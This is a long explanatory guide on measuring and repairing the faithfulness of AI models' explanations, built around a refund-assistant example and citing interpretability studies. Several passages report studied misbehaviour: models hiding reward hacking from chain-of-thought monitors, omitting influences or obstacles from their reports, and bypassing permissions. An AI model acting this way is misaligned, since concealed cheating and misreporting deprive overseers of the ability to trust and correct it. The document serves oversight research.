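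Explanations also tend to help stronger predictors less. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 0.34, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 0.23. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. These large gains are hard to compare with the others because the models could decline to guess, and the overall accuracy seems to count this as an error. Explanations may therefore have helped partly by making the models guess more often. The models' predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, so a language model is a poor substitute for people in this test.

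The score also depends on how far the related input is from the original. When Mayne and colleagues allowed the two descriptions to differ in up to three or five features instead of one, Qwen 3 32B's normalized gain fell steadily. Hong and Roth's participants gained 6 points when the follow-up question supplied extra context and lost 2 when GPT-3.5 had written it. Hong and Roth had only 100 predictions for each kind of question, too few to rank the methods, but the score clearly depends on which related inputs are chosen.

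### Training models to explain themselves better

Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation, so some researchers have tried to train this ability. Most have planted hints in the questions, because they can then remove a hint and see whether the answer changes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a method by Hase and Potts (2026) improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A model can learn to look out for hints without learning much about its other reasons.

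Karvonen and colleagues wanted training that would carry over more widely, so they trained the two Qwen models on the varied experiments that CHIVE had produced, in two separate ways. In one, the model saw its own conversation and a proposed edit, and answered yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. In the other, it wrote an explanation listing the causes, the experiments that supported them and the hypotheses that had failed. Each kind of training used about 20,000 to 40,000 examples.

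The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. The first two columns of figures below show how often a model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. The last two show how often it named the hint as the reason when asked to explain its answer.

| Model | Predicted a change, and the hint mattered | Predicted a change, but it did not | Blamed the hint, and it mattered | Blamed the hint, but it did not |
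|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 99% | 99% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83% | 53% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 19% | 1% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 45% | 1% | 70% | 29% |

Learning to predict the effect of edits worked reasonably well. The small model stopped answering yes to almost every question, and the large one identified more than twice as many real influences without more false alarms. Both also improved on new CHIVE cases, where they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

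Training models to write explanations had mixed results. After training, the small model attributed its answer to the hint just as often when the hint had made no difference as when it had. The large model mentioned more of the hints that had affected its answers, but it also attributed answers to many hints that had not affected them. Counting only the mentions would have made both models look much improved. On new CHIVE cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

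The yes/no question is easier in one important respect because it already names the right thing to consider, whereas a model explaining its behaviour has to find the cause among everything in a long conversation. Karvonen and colleagues add that a partly correct explanation may not address the edit the observer has to judge, so their test could understate what the models learned. The practical lesson for a team is to follow an open request for reasons with questions about specific edits.

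The improvement doesn't appear to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour, then repeated this with examples of Llama's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. An earlier study of the same two models did find that each predicted itself better than the other did on questions with hints, so this isn't settled. But if a different model can learn to predict the behaviour equally well, a team could train that one and leave the model that customers use unchanged.

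### Running the measure on the refund assistant

The refund team should choose its related inputs before it reads any explanations. It could pair past requests that differ in one or two respects, such as the product or the price, and add edited requests where no suitable pair exists. The sample should include both pairs where the assistant's decision changes and pairs where it stays the same. If the assistant refused both requests in 95% of pairs, an observer could be right 95% of the time by always predicting that the decision would stay the same.

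The team then takes these steps:

1. Run the first request in each pair once, and save the decision and the explanation.
2. Run the second request 20 times and record the majority decision. Set aside requests on which the assistant is close to evenly split.
3. Ask an observer to predict that majority decision from the two requests and the first decision.
4. In a new conversation, ask again with the assistant's explanation added.
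5. In another new conversation, replace it with an explanation that a different model has written for the same decision.

Using the majority decision removes most of the chance variation that limited the scores in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. Human observers can't forget their first prediction, so the team should divide them into groups that each see one version. If support staff will read the explanations, some observers should be support staff. Adding a strong language model as an observer shows whether the explanations reveal anything that a careful reading of the request would not.

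The team also has to choose which text to test. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, short explanations written for the user were more helpful than reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. Hong and Roth found little difference between the two. Asking the assistant to rate its confidence as high, medium or low is also useful. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence and by 8.9 when it reported medium confidence. Across all the models, answers given with high confidence were no more likely to be correct, so the team can use the ratings to choose which explanations to read first, but not to judge which decisions to trust.

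Here are constructed results for 400 pairs:

| | Right with the explanation | Wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 270 | 18 |
| Wrong without it | 46 | 66 |

The observer was right 288 times without explanations (72%) and 316 times with them (79%), so the normalized gain is 0.07 / 0.28 = 0.25. Only the 64 predictions that changed provide evidence of an effect. If b is the number that improved, c the number that got worse and n the number of pairs, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is approximately

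(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here that is 3 to 11 percentage points, or a normalized gain of roughly 0.11 to 0.39. The formula assumes the pairs are independent, so the team shouldn't reuse one request in dozens of pairs.

A gain of 0.25 would be in line with many of Mayne and colleagues' results. It would justify using the assistant's explanations as a source of hypotheses, but not accepting any one of them, since 18 predictions went from right to wrong. The team should read those 18 first. If most of them involve expensive lamps, for example, the assistant may be leaving price out of its explanations. The team should also compare the gain with the one from the other model's explanations. If that is 0.24, the assistant's explanations add almost nothing that another model could not have inferred from the request and the refusal.

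If the gain is close to zero, the team should check the baseline before concluding that the explanations are uninformative. Explanations can add little if the observer is already right 95% of the time without them. If the baseline is only 60%, the observer may be too weak to use the explanations, or they may not address how the related requests differ. Trying a stronger observer and a new set of pairs can separate these possibilities. Even explanations that do not help on average may contain a useful hypothesis about a particular failure, which takes only a few dozen runs to test.

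If the whole interval for a score lies below zero, people would predict the assistant better without reading its explanations. The team should then stop showing the explanations to staff as reasons for the decision, and calculate the score separately for each product, price range and type of complaint. It should also calculate these separate scores after a good result, because wrongful refusals are a small share of all requests and could have a negative score while the overall score is positive.

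## What a claim about internal causes needs

If deleting "The hinge cannot fail." stops the refusals, the refund team knows that the sentence matters. The team still doesn't know whether the sentence outweighed the photograph or made the assistant misread it.

### Two programs that give the same answers

Editing the input may not be enough to test a claim about internal causes, as two small programs show. Each program stores its reading of the hinge as "broken" or "intact" and then decides whether to pay.

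- **The outweighing program** reads the hinge correctly. It pays if the reading is "broken" and the policy does not contain the sentence.
- **The misreading program** reads the hinge as "broken" only if the photograph shows a break and the policy does not contain the sentence. It pays whenever the reading is "broken".

| Photograph shows a break | Policy contains the sentence | Outweighing program | Misreading program |
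|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Reads "broken", pays | Reads "broken", pays |
| Yes | Yes | Reads "broken", refuses | Reads "intact", refuses |
| No | No | Reads "intact", refuses | Reads "intact", refuses |
| No | Yes | Reads "intact", refuses | Reads "intact", refuses |

The programs make the same decisions in all four cases, so a test that changes only the photograph and the sentence cannot distinguish them. They differ only in the reading they store when the photograph shows a break and the policy contains the sentence.

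Telling the assistant to go by the photograph may help separate the two possible causes, but it might also make the assistant look at the photograph more carefully and stop misreading it. Each new edit can rule out some internal processes, but others will still fit all the results so far.

The same gap exists in the randomNum case. CHIVE's investigating agent concluded that the names "max" and "min" had overridden Gemma's own correct reasoning. Renaming the parameters removed the error, which supports the claim that the names caused it. But renaming would also have removed the error if Gemma had never worked out the upper limit and had taken the range from the names, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that the names overrode correct reasoning.

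### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can read a network's activations by recording them while the model runs normally, or intervene by changing them to see whether the output changes. Reading the stored value would distinguish the two programs. So would setting it to "broken" while the sentence is in the policy, because the misreading program would then pay and the outweighing program would still refuse.

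Looking only at what a program stores can mislead, though. A program might store a correct reading but never use it, and decide from a second, distorted one. Someone who found the correct reading would think the program had used it but given more weight to something else. Changing the unused reading would expose the mistake, because the decision would stay the same.

A real network has no stored value labelled "hinge". Its activations are long lists of numbers, and researchers use several tools to interpret them:

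- **A sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation h into a few features from a large learned set, so that h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … . Each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Almost all the f values are zero. A person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.
- **An activation oracle** is a language model with extra training that lets it take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as "Does the model think that the hinge is broken?"
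- **A natural-language autoencoder** consists of two language models. One describes an activation h in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version ĥ close to the original, by reducing ‖h − ĥ‖².

Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders produce text that, like a model's explanation of itself, can be plausible without being faithful. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the autoencoders'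 descriptions often contained false details about the input. The general theme was more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

Researchers commonly intervene in two ways. Steering adds a pattern to the activations, as Lindsey did when he injected "bread". Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, as in the swap of Texas for California. The refund team could run the request without the sentence, copy the activations for the photograph, and paste them into a run with the sentence. If the assistant then paid the refund, the sentence probably influenced the decision at least partly through those activations.

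Fraser-Taliente and colleagues both read and steered a model's activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random pattern.

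The edit from "reward" to "penalty" is better evidence than an earlier experiment in which the researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The rhyme edit succeeded only about half the time, and because the new description contained the word "mouse", it might simply have made that word more likely. The edit to "penalty" did not name the new answer. However, the researchers caution that Opus's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

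Reading the descriptions can also suggest an explanation for researchers to check by another method. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus used the calculator but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. It might have planned to hide the tool's result, or it might have worked out the answer beforehand and used that. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it gave its answer. A separate analysis, which estimated how much each feature contributed to the output, found an "ends in 91" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem and contributed more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. Together, the two methods make it more likely that Opus used an answer it had already worked out, though neither method changed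 the model's activations.

### Do reading tools help predict behaviour?

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of CHIVE's experiments to test all three reading tools. They gave a predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation with Gemma-3-27B and a proposed edit to the prompt. The agent estimated the probability that the edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It had only this information in the transcript-only baseline, but could also call one of the tools up to five times in the other conditions.

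The researchers scored the agent by how often it gave a higher probability to an edit that worked than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. They then repeated the test with two other predictor agents.

| Predictor agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
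| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's significantly worse. Allowing more calls didn't help, nor did having another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings overnight. The tools also didn't help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

Opus changed its answer on 8% to 16% of the edits, depending on the tool, so the agents were not simply ignoring the tools. When it changed its answer after using the natural-language autoencoder, it usually switched to predicting no effect. This lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that did change the behaviour and raised it from 74% to 81% on those that did not.

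One reason for the lack of improvement is that the descriptions rarely linked a cause to its effect. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 cases in which an edit had changed the behaviour. They found only 3 cases (0.6%) where any description that the agent requested explicitly stated that the edited factor caused the behaviour. When they checked the descriptions for every token, the share rose only to 1.2%. Weaker clues were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could learn from the conversation.

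Such clues could even mislead the agent. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Famous streamers came up in the descriptions, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the agent had correctly leaned towards the default as the cause.

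In other cases the descriptions helped. Gemma explained a code snippet as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the agent at first thought that the surrounding code had suggested this. The descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation but never mentioned the surrounding code. The agent correctly switched to predicting that Gemma would give the same explanation for the snippet alone.

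### What the missing improvement means

Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly inside the network. The researchers also let the agent only read the network's internals, because steering or patching them would come close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't show how useful interventions are.

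The same kinds of tools have also worked on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested models that gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. Their activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide that it did so. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could sometimes discover the cause of its behavior even without the training data.

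Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from where the cause is. A hidden word stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already. If a tool reports "hinge" and "cannot fail" while the refund assistant is working, the team learns only what it could already read in the request.

The test also measures something slightly different from what a claim about internal causes needs. A tool that correctly distinguished the outweighing program from the misreading program would not score any better for it, because both programs respond identically to the edits. A tool's readings could therefore be right even if they don't improve predictions. But researchers can check which part of a prompt matters, and if a tool can't help them identify it, they have less reason to trust the tool on questions they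 can't check.

### Claims about what a model believed

Checking claims about internal causes is an especially serious problem in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety tests. Karvonen and colleagues give two examples from recent cards: a claim that a model considered it legitimate to get round its permissions, and a claim that a model knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour.

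Both statements describe an internal state, but the first also suggests a cause. The first is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had thought that doing so was illegitimate. Researchers could test this by clearly forbidding the bypass and seeing whether the model stops, much as AISI did when it made the limits explicit for Astra. Changing the relevant internal state would be a more direct test, if researchers could find it.

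Researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, and a representation of deception at that point may not mean the model intended to deceive anyone. Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so it is hard to know how much the tool added.

Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their readings changed when the belief probably would. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, which should have made Opus 4.6 less likely to suspect a test. The share of responses in which the readings indicated suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. This is decent evidence that the readings track suspicion, but not that suspicion changed how Opus behaved. The researchers also warn against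 treating a reading of 20% as a 20% belief.

Karvonen and colleagues still consider such tools valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that other methods cannot. But they treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on tests with known answers. That seems right, since a causal claim still needs an experiment, even when a tool's reading gives good reason to run one.

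### Guiding an explanation with attention

Researchers can also use internal measurements to change the explanation itself. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, tried this on questions with planted hints:

1. They collected cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question.
2. They worked backwards through the network from the hinted answer and gave each token i in the question a relevance score Rᵢ, an estimate of how much it had contributed.
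3. They asked the model for its reasons. While it wrote them, they increased its attention to the relevant tokens.

Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. If Aᵢ is the model's normal attention to token i, the adjusted attention is

A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + αRᵢ,

where α sets the strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers made this change in layers 17 to 19, around where the model starts to settle on an answer. They set α to 0.06, because stronger settings made the text increasingly repetitive.

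A language model then judged whether each explanation mentioned the hint or relied on it. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 93% of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 changed answers per type of hint. The open question was "What were the reasons behind your choice?" The direct question included an instruction for the model to list separately any hint from outside the question.

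| Type of hint | Open question | Open question, guided | Direct question | Direct question, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 8.6% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Answer in metadata | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| A professor's endorsement | 36.1% | 47.7% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |

Guidance made the model mention every type of hint more often. But for three of the four types, switching to the direct question had a much larger effect and required no access to the network. The direct question also suggests that there was a hint, so a model might name one that made no difference. Adjusting α separately for each explanation further improved the open-question results, to between 15% and 62%.

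Alon and colleagues tested only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, so their results don't show how often guidance would make a model attribute its answer to a hint that had no effect. That matters because the small Qwen model that Karvonen and colleagues trained to explain itself attributed its answers to irrelevant hints about as often as to real ones.

An explanation can mention the hint that influenced the answer and still be false in other parts. One question asked how many $15.60 footballs a team could buy with $90. The answer is five, but the hint was a piece of grading code that gave six. In its guided explanation, the model reached six with an invented calculation, dividing $99.50 instead of $90 by $15.60, and then added that this matched the grading code.

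The experiment shows that attention in these layers affects what the model writes about its reasons. It is weaker evidence of how the model chose its answer. The evidence that the hint mattered came from changing the input. The relevance scores are estimates, and the researchers did not check them by intervening while the model was answering. In the refund case, the words "cannot fail" could receive a high score whether they outweighed the photograph or made the assistant misread it.

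### Wording the claim in a report

A report should claim no more than its evidence supports. The invented example wordings below, for the refund case, are ordered from the weakest claim to the strongest. They follow the four claims set out at the start, but also distinguish claims about one request from claims about many, and evidence from reading the model's internals from evidence from intervening on them.

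| Claim | Wording | Evidence to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | "The assistant gave this reason when we asked about request 0417." | The unedited text, the exact question and input, the model version and settings, and whether the text is a trace, a summary or a post-hoc explanation |
| Visible fault | "The explanation accepts that the hinge broke, then treats it as unbreakable." | The quoted words, the photograph, the policy, and a second reader's code |
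| Behaviour on one request | "Deleting the sentence about hinges cut refusals of request 0417 from 27 of 30 runs to 4 of 30." | The prediction written beforehand, a fresh baseline, the control edit, and the 95% interval for the drop (54 to 87 points) |
| Behaviour across requests | "Deleting the policy's claim about the product cut refusals by at least 50 points on 16 of 20 new requests." | How the team chose the requests, all 20 results, and the four exceptions |
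| Internal state | "While the assistant processed request 0417, we could read from its activations that the hinge was broken." | The layer and tokens, the tool's error rate, readings for intact hinges, and what the transcript alone reveals |
| Internal cause | "With the sentence still in the policy, changing this state from 'intact' to 'broken' cut refusals from 27 of 30 runs to 6 of 30." | The exact change, a random change of the same size, its effect on unrelated answers, and results on other requests |

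The last two wordings describe different possible findings. The first would fit the outweighing program, and the second would fit the misreading program. Even the second supports only a claim about that state under the conditions tested, because the network may also produce refusals in other ways. A team that reaches its model only through a provider's interface usually can't see or change the activations, so it should make only the behavioural claims.

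Words such as "knew", "believed" and "ignored" easily turn a behavioural finding into an internal one. Here is the same result written badly and well:

- **Bad:** "The assistant knew that the hinge was broken but believed that the policy mattered more."
- **Good:** "The assistant mentioned the broken hinge and refused the refund. Deleting one sentence from the policy stopped most of these refusals. We have not tested whether that sentence outweighed the photograph or changed how the assistant read it."

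## Repairing the fault and testing the repair

Deleting "The hinge cannot fail" would stop most of the refund assistant's wrongful refusals for this lamp, no matter how the sentence causes them. But similar claims in the policy caused wrongful refusals for other products, and the shop may add more such claims next month, so the team also needs a repair for the whole failure mode.

### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

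The best repair to try first depends on where the tests showed the assistant going wrong.

| Tested diagnosis | Repair to try first | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions leave it unclear which priority wins | State the ranking | "If a photograph shows a broken part, go by the photograph, even if this policy describes the part as unbreakable." |
| The assistant misses a rule that is far back in the conversation | Move the rule nearer to the request, or repeat it | Put the ranking after the customer's latest message |
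| The trace reaches the right decision and the answer violates it | Check the draft before sending it | Ask whether the draft refuses a refund that the evidence supports |
| The fault persists however the team words and places the instructions | Change the training data | Train the model further on varied requests with correct decisions |

Stating the ranking costs almost nothing, and an instruction that put shutdown first was enough to make Gemini comply in Google DeepMind's experiment.

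Reminders have a more mixed record. After the user's conflicting request, Kariyappa and Suh added a fixed message telling the model to follow the higher-priority instruction. The message sharply reduced rule-following failures in long conversations but sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse on safety examples. It stated the ranking of the instructions near the request, without repeating the rule itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether stating the ranking or placing it there helped.

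Changing the training data comes last because it is expensive and can alter behaviour unrelated to refunds. However, Kariyappa and Suh cite a 2024 study by Wallace and colleagues in which training on invented conflicts between instructions made models better at following the right one. The refund team's examples would need to include requests where the policy should take precedence. If every example with a photograph ended in a refund, the model might learn to grant a refund whenever there is one.

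### Checking the input or the draft

Kariyappa and Suh also tested two checks that a model can run without further training. In the input check, a second copy of the model reads the conversation while the first writes its response. The second copy judges only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If it does, the software discards the response, adds a warning that describes the conflict, and starts again. In the output check, the model finishes a draft, reviews it for violations, and uses its own feedback to rewrite the draft if it finds any.

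| | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Failures it can reach | Missed instructions and wrong rankings | Both of these, and right decisions that the answer violates |
| Median response time (46.8 seconds with no check) | 54.8 seconds (+17%) | 69.4 seconds (+48%) |
| Fewer failures under adaptive pressure, Gemma-4-31B-IT | 56% | 49% |
| Fewer failures under adaptive pressure, GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |

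The times come from Gemma's responses to requests with no conflict, so they don't include the cost of rewriting anything.

On the ordinary rule-following examples, the output check reduced failures by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. These reductions are relative, so a model that failed on 200 of the 541 examples without the check would still fail on 2 to 38 with it. The input check helped less on these examples.

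Both checks did worse under adaptive pressure, where the conflicting requests changed in response to the model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less than the other two models. In almost all the cases that still failed with the input check, the check had detected the conflict, so the model had usually been warned. The output check more often accepted a bad draft. Better detection would therefore help the output check much more than the input check.

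False alarms also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's output check wrongly reported a conflict in 330 of 1,590 safety requests that contained none (20.8%), while Gemma's and GPT-5.3's never did. These reports were about the user's request, so they did not necessarily lead to a rewrite. The checks barely affected Gemma's accuracy on ordinary requests, which was 98.4% with no check, 97.9% with the input check and 98.3% with the output check. Kariyappa and Suh do not give this comparison for Sonnet, where it would have been more useful.

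The refund team can't copy these checks exactly, because its problem is a conflict between a photograph and a factual claim in a document. It could have the model describe the photograph in a separate conversation without the policy, then compare the draft decision with that description. The policy sentence can't influence the description, so this check could work however the sentence causes the refusals. It would not help if the photograph were too dark for the model to read.

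### Testing the repair

A repair that stops the known failures may cause others, so the team needs four sets of test cases:

1. **The original failures.** These show whether the repair works on the requests that prompted it.
2. **New requests of the same kind.** Someone who has been adjusting a prompt for days may have fitted it to the original failures.
3. **Requests where the priority should win.** The policy is right about many things, including time limits and damage that it excludes.
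4. **Unrelated tasks.** The same assistant may also change delivery addresses or answer questions about bulbs.

Suppose the policy also contains a valid rule that the shop gives no refund for damage reported more than 30 days after delivery. The team tries two fixes. The broad one adds "Photographs take priority over this policy." The narrow one adds the ranking from the earlier table, followed by "All time limits and exclusions still apply." The team runs each request 20 times and counts it as passed if the assistant is right in at least 18 runs. These are constructed results:

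| Test cases | Passed before | With the broad fix | With the narrow fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 original failures | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| 40 new requests of the same kind | 6 | 37 | 36 |
| 40 requests with real damage, reported too late | 38 | 11 | 37 |
| 100 unrelated tasks | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| All 198 | 139 (70%) | 158 (80%) | 183 (92%) |

The broad fix removes the override, but it also makes the assistant ignore the time limit. A photograph can prove that a hinge broke, but not that the customer reported it in time. A team that tested only the first two sets would slightly prefer the broad fix. The overall pass rate also rises by ten percentage points, despite the loss of at least 27 correct refusals. The team should therefore report the sets separately and decide in advance how large a loss it will accept in each.

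The third set should cover several situations in which the policy or the assistant's caution is right. For example, the photograph might show a different lamp or an intact hinge. The set should also include long conversations if customers have them.

Testing on a hundred unrelated tasks can miss a small amount of damage. Even if the 94 tasks that passed before the narrow fix all pass after it, the fix could still break about 3% of such tasks. A shop that handles 10,000 of them a month would then see about 300 new failures. The more unrelated tasks the assistant handles, the larger this test set needs to be.

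If the team rewrites the fix after seeing the results, it needs to test the new version on new requests, because the old ones have influenced the wording. The old requests are still worth keeping as regression tests, which the team reruns after each change to catch anything that has got worse.

### Better explanations are weak evidence of repair

After the fix, the assistant may start writing "I went by the photograph, as the policy instructs." This doesn't show that the fix worked, because the assistant can repeat the new instruction's wording whether or not the instruction affects its decision.

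When Kariyappa and Suh ran either check, the remaining failures shifted towards cases where the trace reached the right decision but the response violated it. Someone who read only the traces could conclude that the model had stopped misranking instructions, and would miss the responses that still broke the rules. The team should therefore judge the repair by the assistant's responses.

### Why rewarding good explanations can spoil them

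A team that trains its model might be tempted to reward explanations that state the right priorities. The training score could then be

score = correctness of the decision + λ × a reader's approval of the explanation,

where λ sets how much the explanation counts. The assistant could earn approval by weighing the evidence properly. It could also earn it by continuing to obey the sentence about hinges and no longer mentioning it. The second change affects only the text, so it may be easier to learn.

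Experiments on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, have had a similar result. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that penalising models for revealing such cheating in their traces led them to hide their intent and keep cheating.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). They trained a small Qwen model on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the tests it could see and for avoiding detection by a monitor that read its traces. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its trace. This version cheated on 86.3% of problems, and a monitor reading the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating. The monitor wrongly flagged 2.9% of the honest solutions, a higher rate than for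 the dishonest ones. Because the researchers chose this version for its concealment, the figures show how severe the problem can be but don't measure how common it is.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to make the traces informative again without rewarding the monitor's approval. For each problem x, the model wrote n traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace zᵢ and its output oᵢ was

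rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. A trace earns a reward if it makes its own output more likely than the traces for that problem do on average. If a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If every trace makes the output equally likely, the reward is zero, however sensible the traces sound.

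A model could also score well by developing a private code that links traces to outputs. To discourage this, the full method limits how far the model's outputs can differ from the original model's outputs for the same trace.

| Version of the model | Cheated | Solved the problem | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
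| Rewarded for informative traces, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Rewarded for informative traces, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method helped considerably, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, so it is easier to avoid spoiling the traces than to restore them.

Leaving explanations out of the reward reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that using traces to find and patch flaws in training can put pressure on later traces. If a team keeps removing the faults it can see in explanations, the remaining faults will increasingly be ones that explanations don't reveal.

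Training on answers alone can affect the trace too. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The traces matched what the model did in one run but not in the other, which used a common technique of penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from only two runs.

Damage to explanations may also be hard to detect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let graders see reasoning traces while training several released models, and found no clear sign of harm. Redwood Research, a safety group, mostly agreed, but pointed out in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that a model could learn to suppress one rare kind of statement while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. In the refund case, the assistant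 might stop mentioning the policy in its few wrongful refusals while its explanations of other decisions stayed as useful as before.

If the refund team trains its model, it should reward the decision and leave the explanation ungraded. It should also avoid filling the training examples with explanations written by staff, since the assistant could learn to imitate them without making decisions the way they describe. After training, the team should measure again how well the assistant's explanations predict its behaviour, with a separate score for wrongful refusals.

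### When to repeat the work

The team should rerun its regression tests whenever the model version, the prompt, the tools or the group of users changes.

A new model version may no longer need the fix, or may apply it too broadly, so the team should test the version with and without it. Similar overall scores can hide a change that matters for diagnosis. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reported that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The team will also need to recheck how far it can rely on the traces, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that they will become less dependable evidence as models advance.

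Editing the policy also changes the prompt. A new sentence such as "Our glass does not crack" could bring the old fault back, and a longer policy could push the ranking further from the request. A new tool can add another source that conflicts with the photograph. If the assistant gains access to a warehouse database that lists the lamp as "no fault found", it may follow that entry instead of the photograph, and an instruction about the policy might not prevent this.

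When a new group of users arrives, the team should do more than rerun its regression tests, which can only catch faults it already knows to look for. If the shop starts selling to restaurants, the requests may involve bulk orders, longer conversations and different terms, none of which appear in the existing cases. The team should collect a fresh sample of the model's decisions and explanations from conversations with the new customers and code them as it did the first time.
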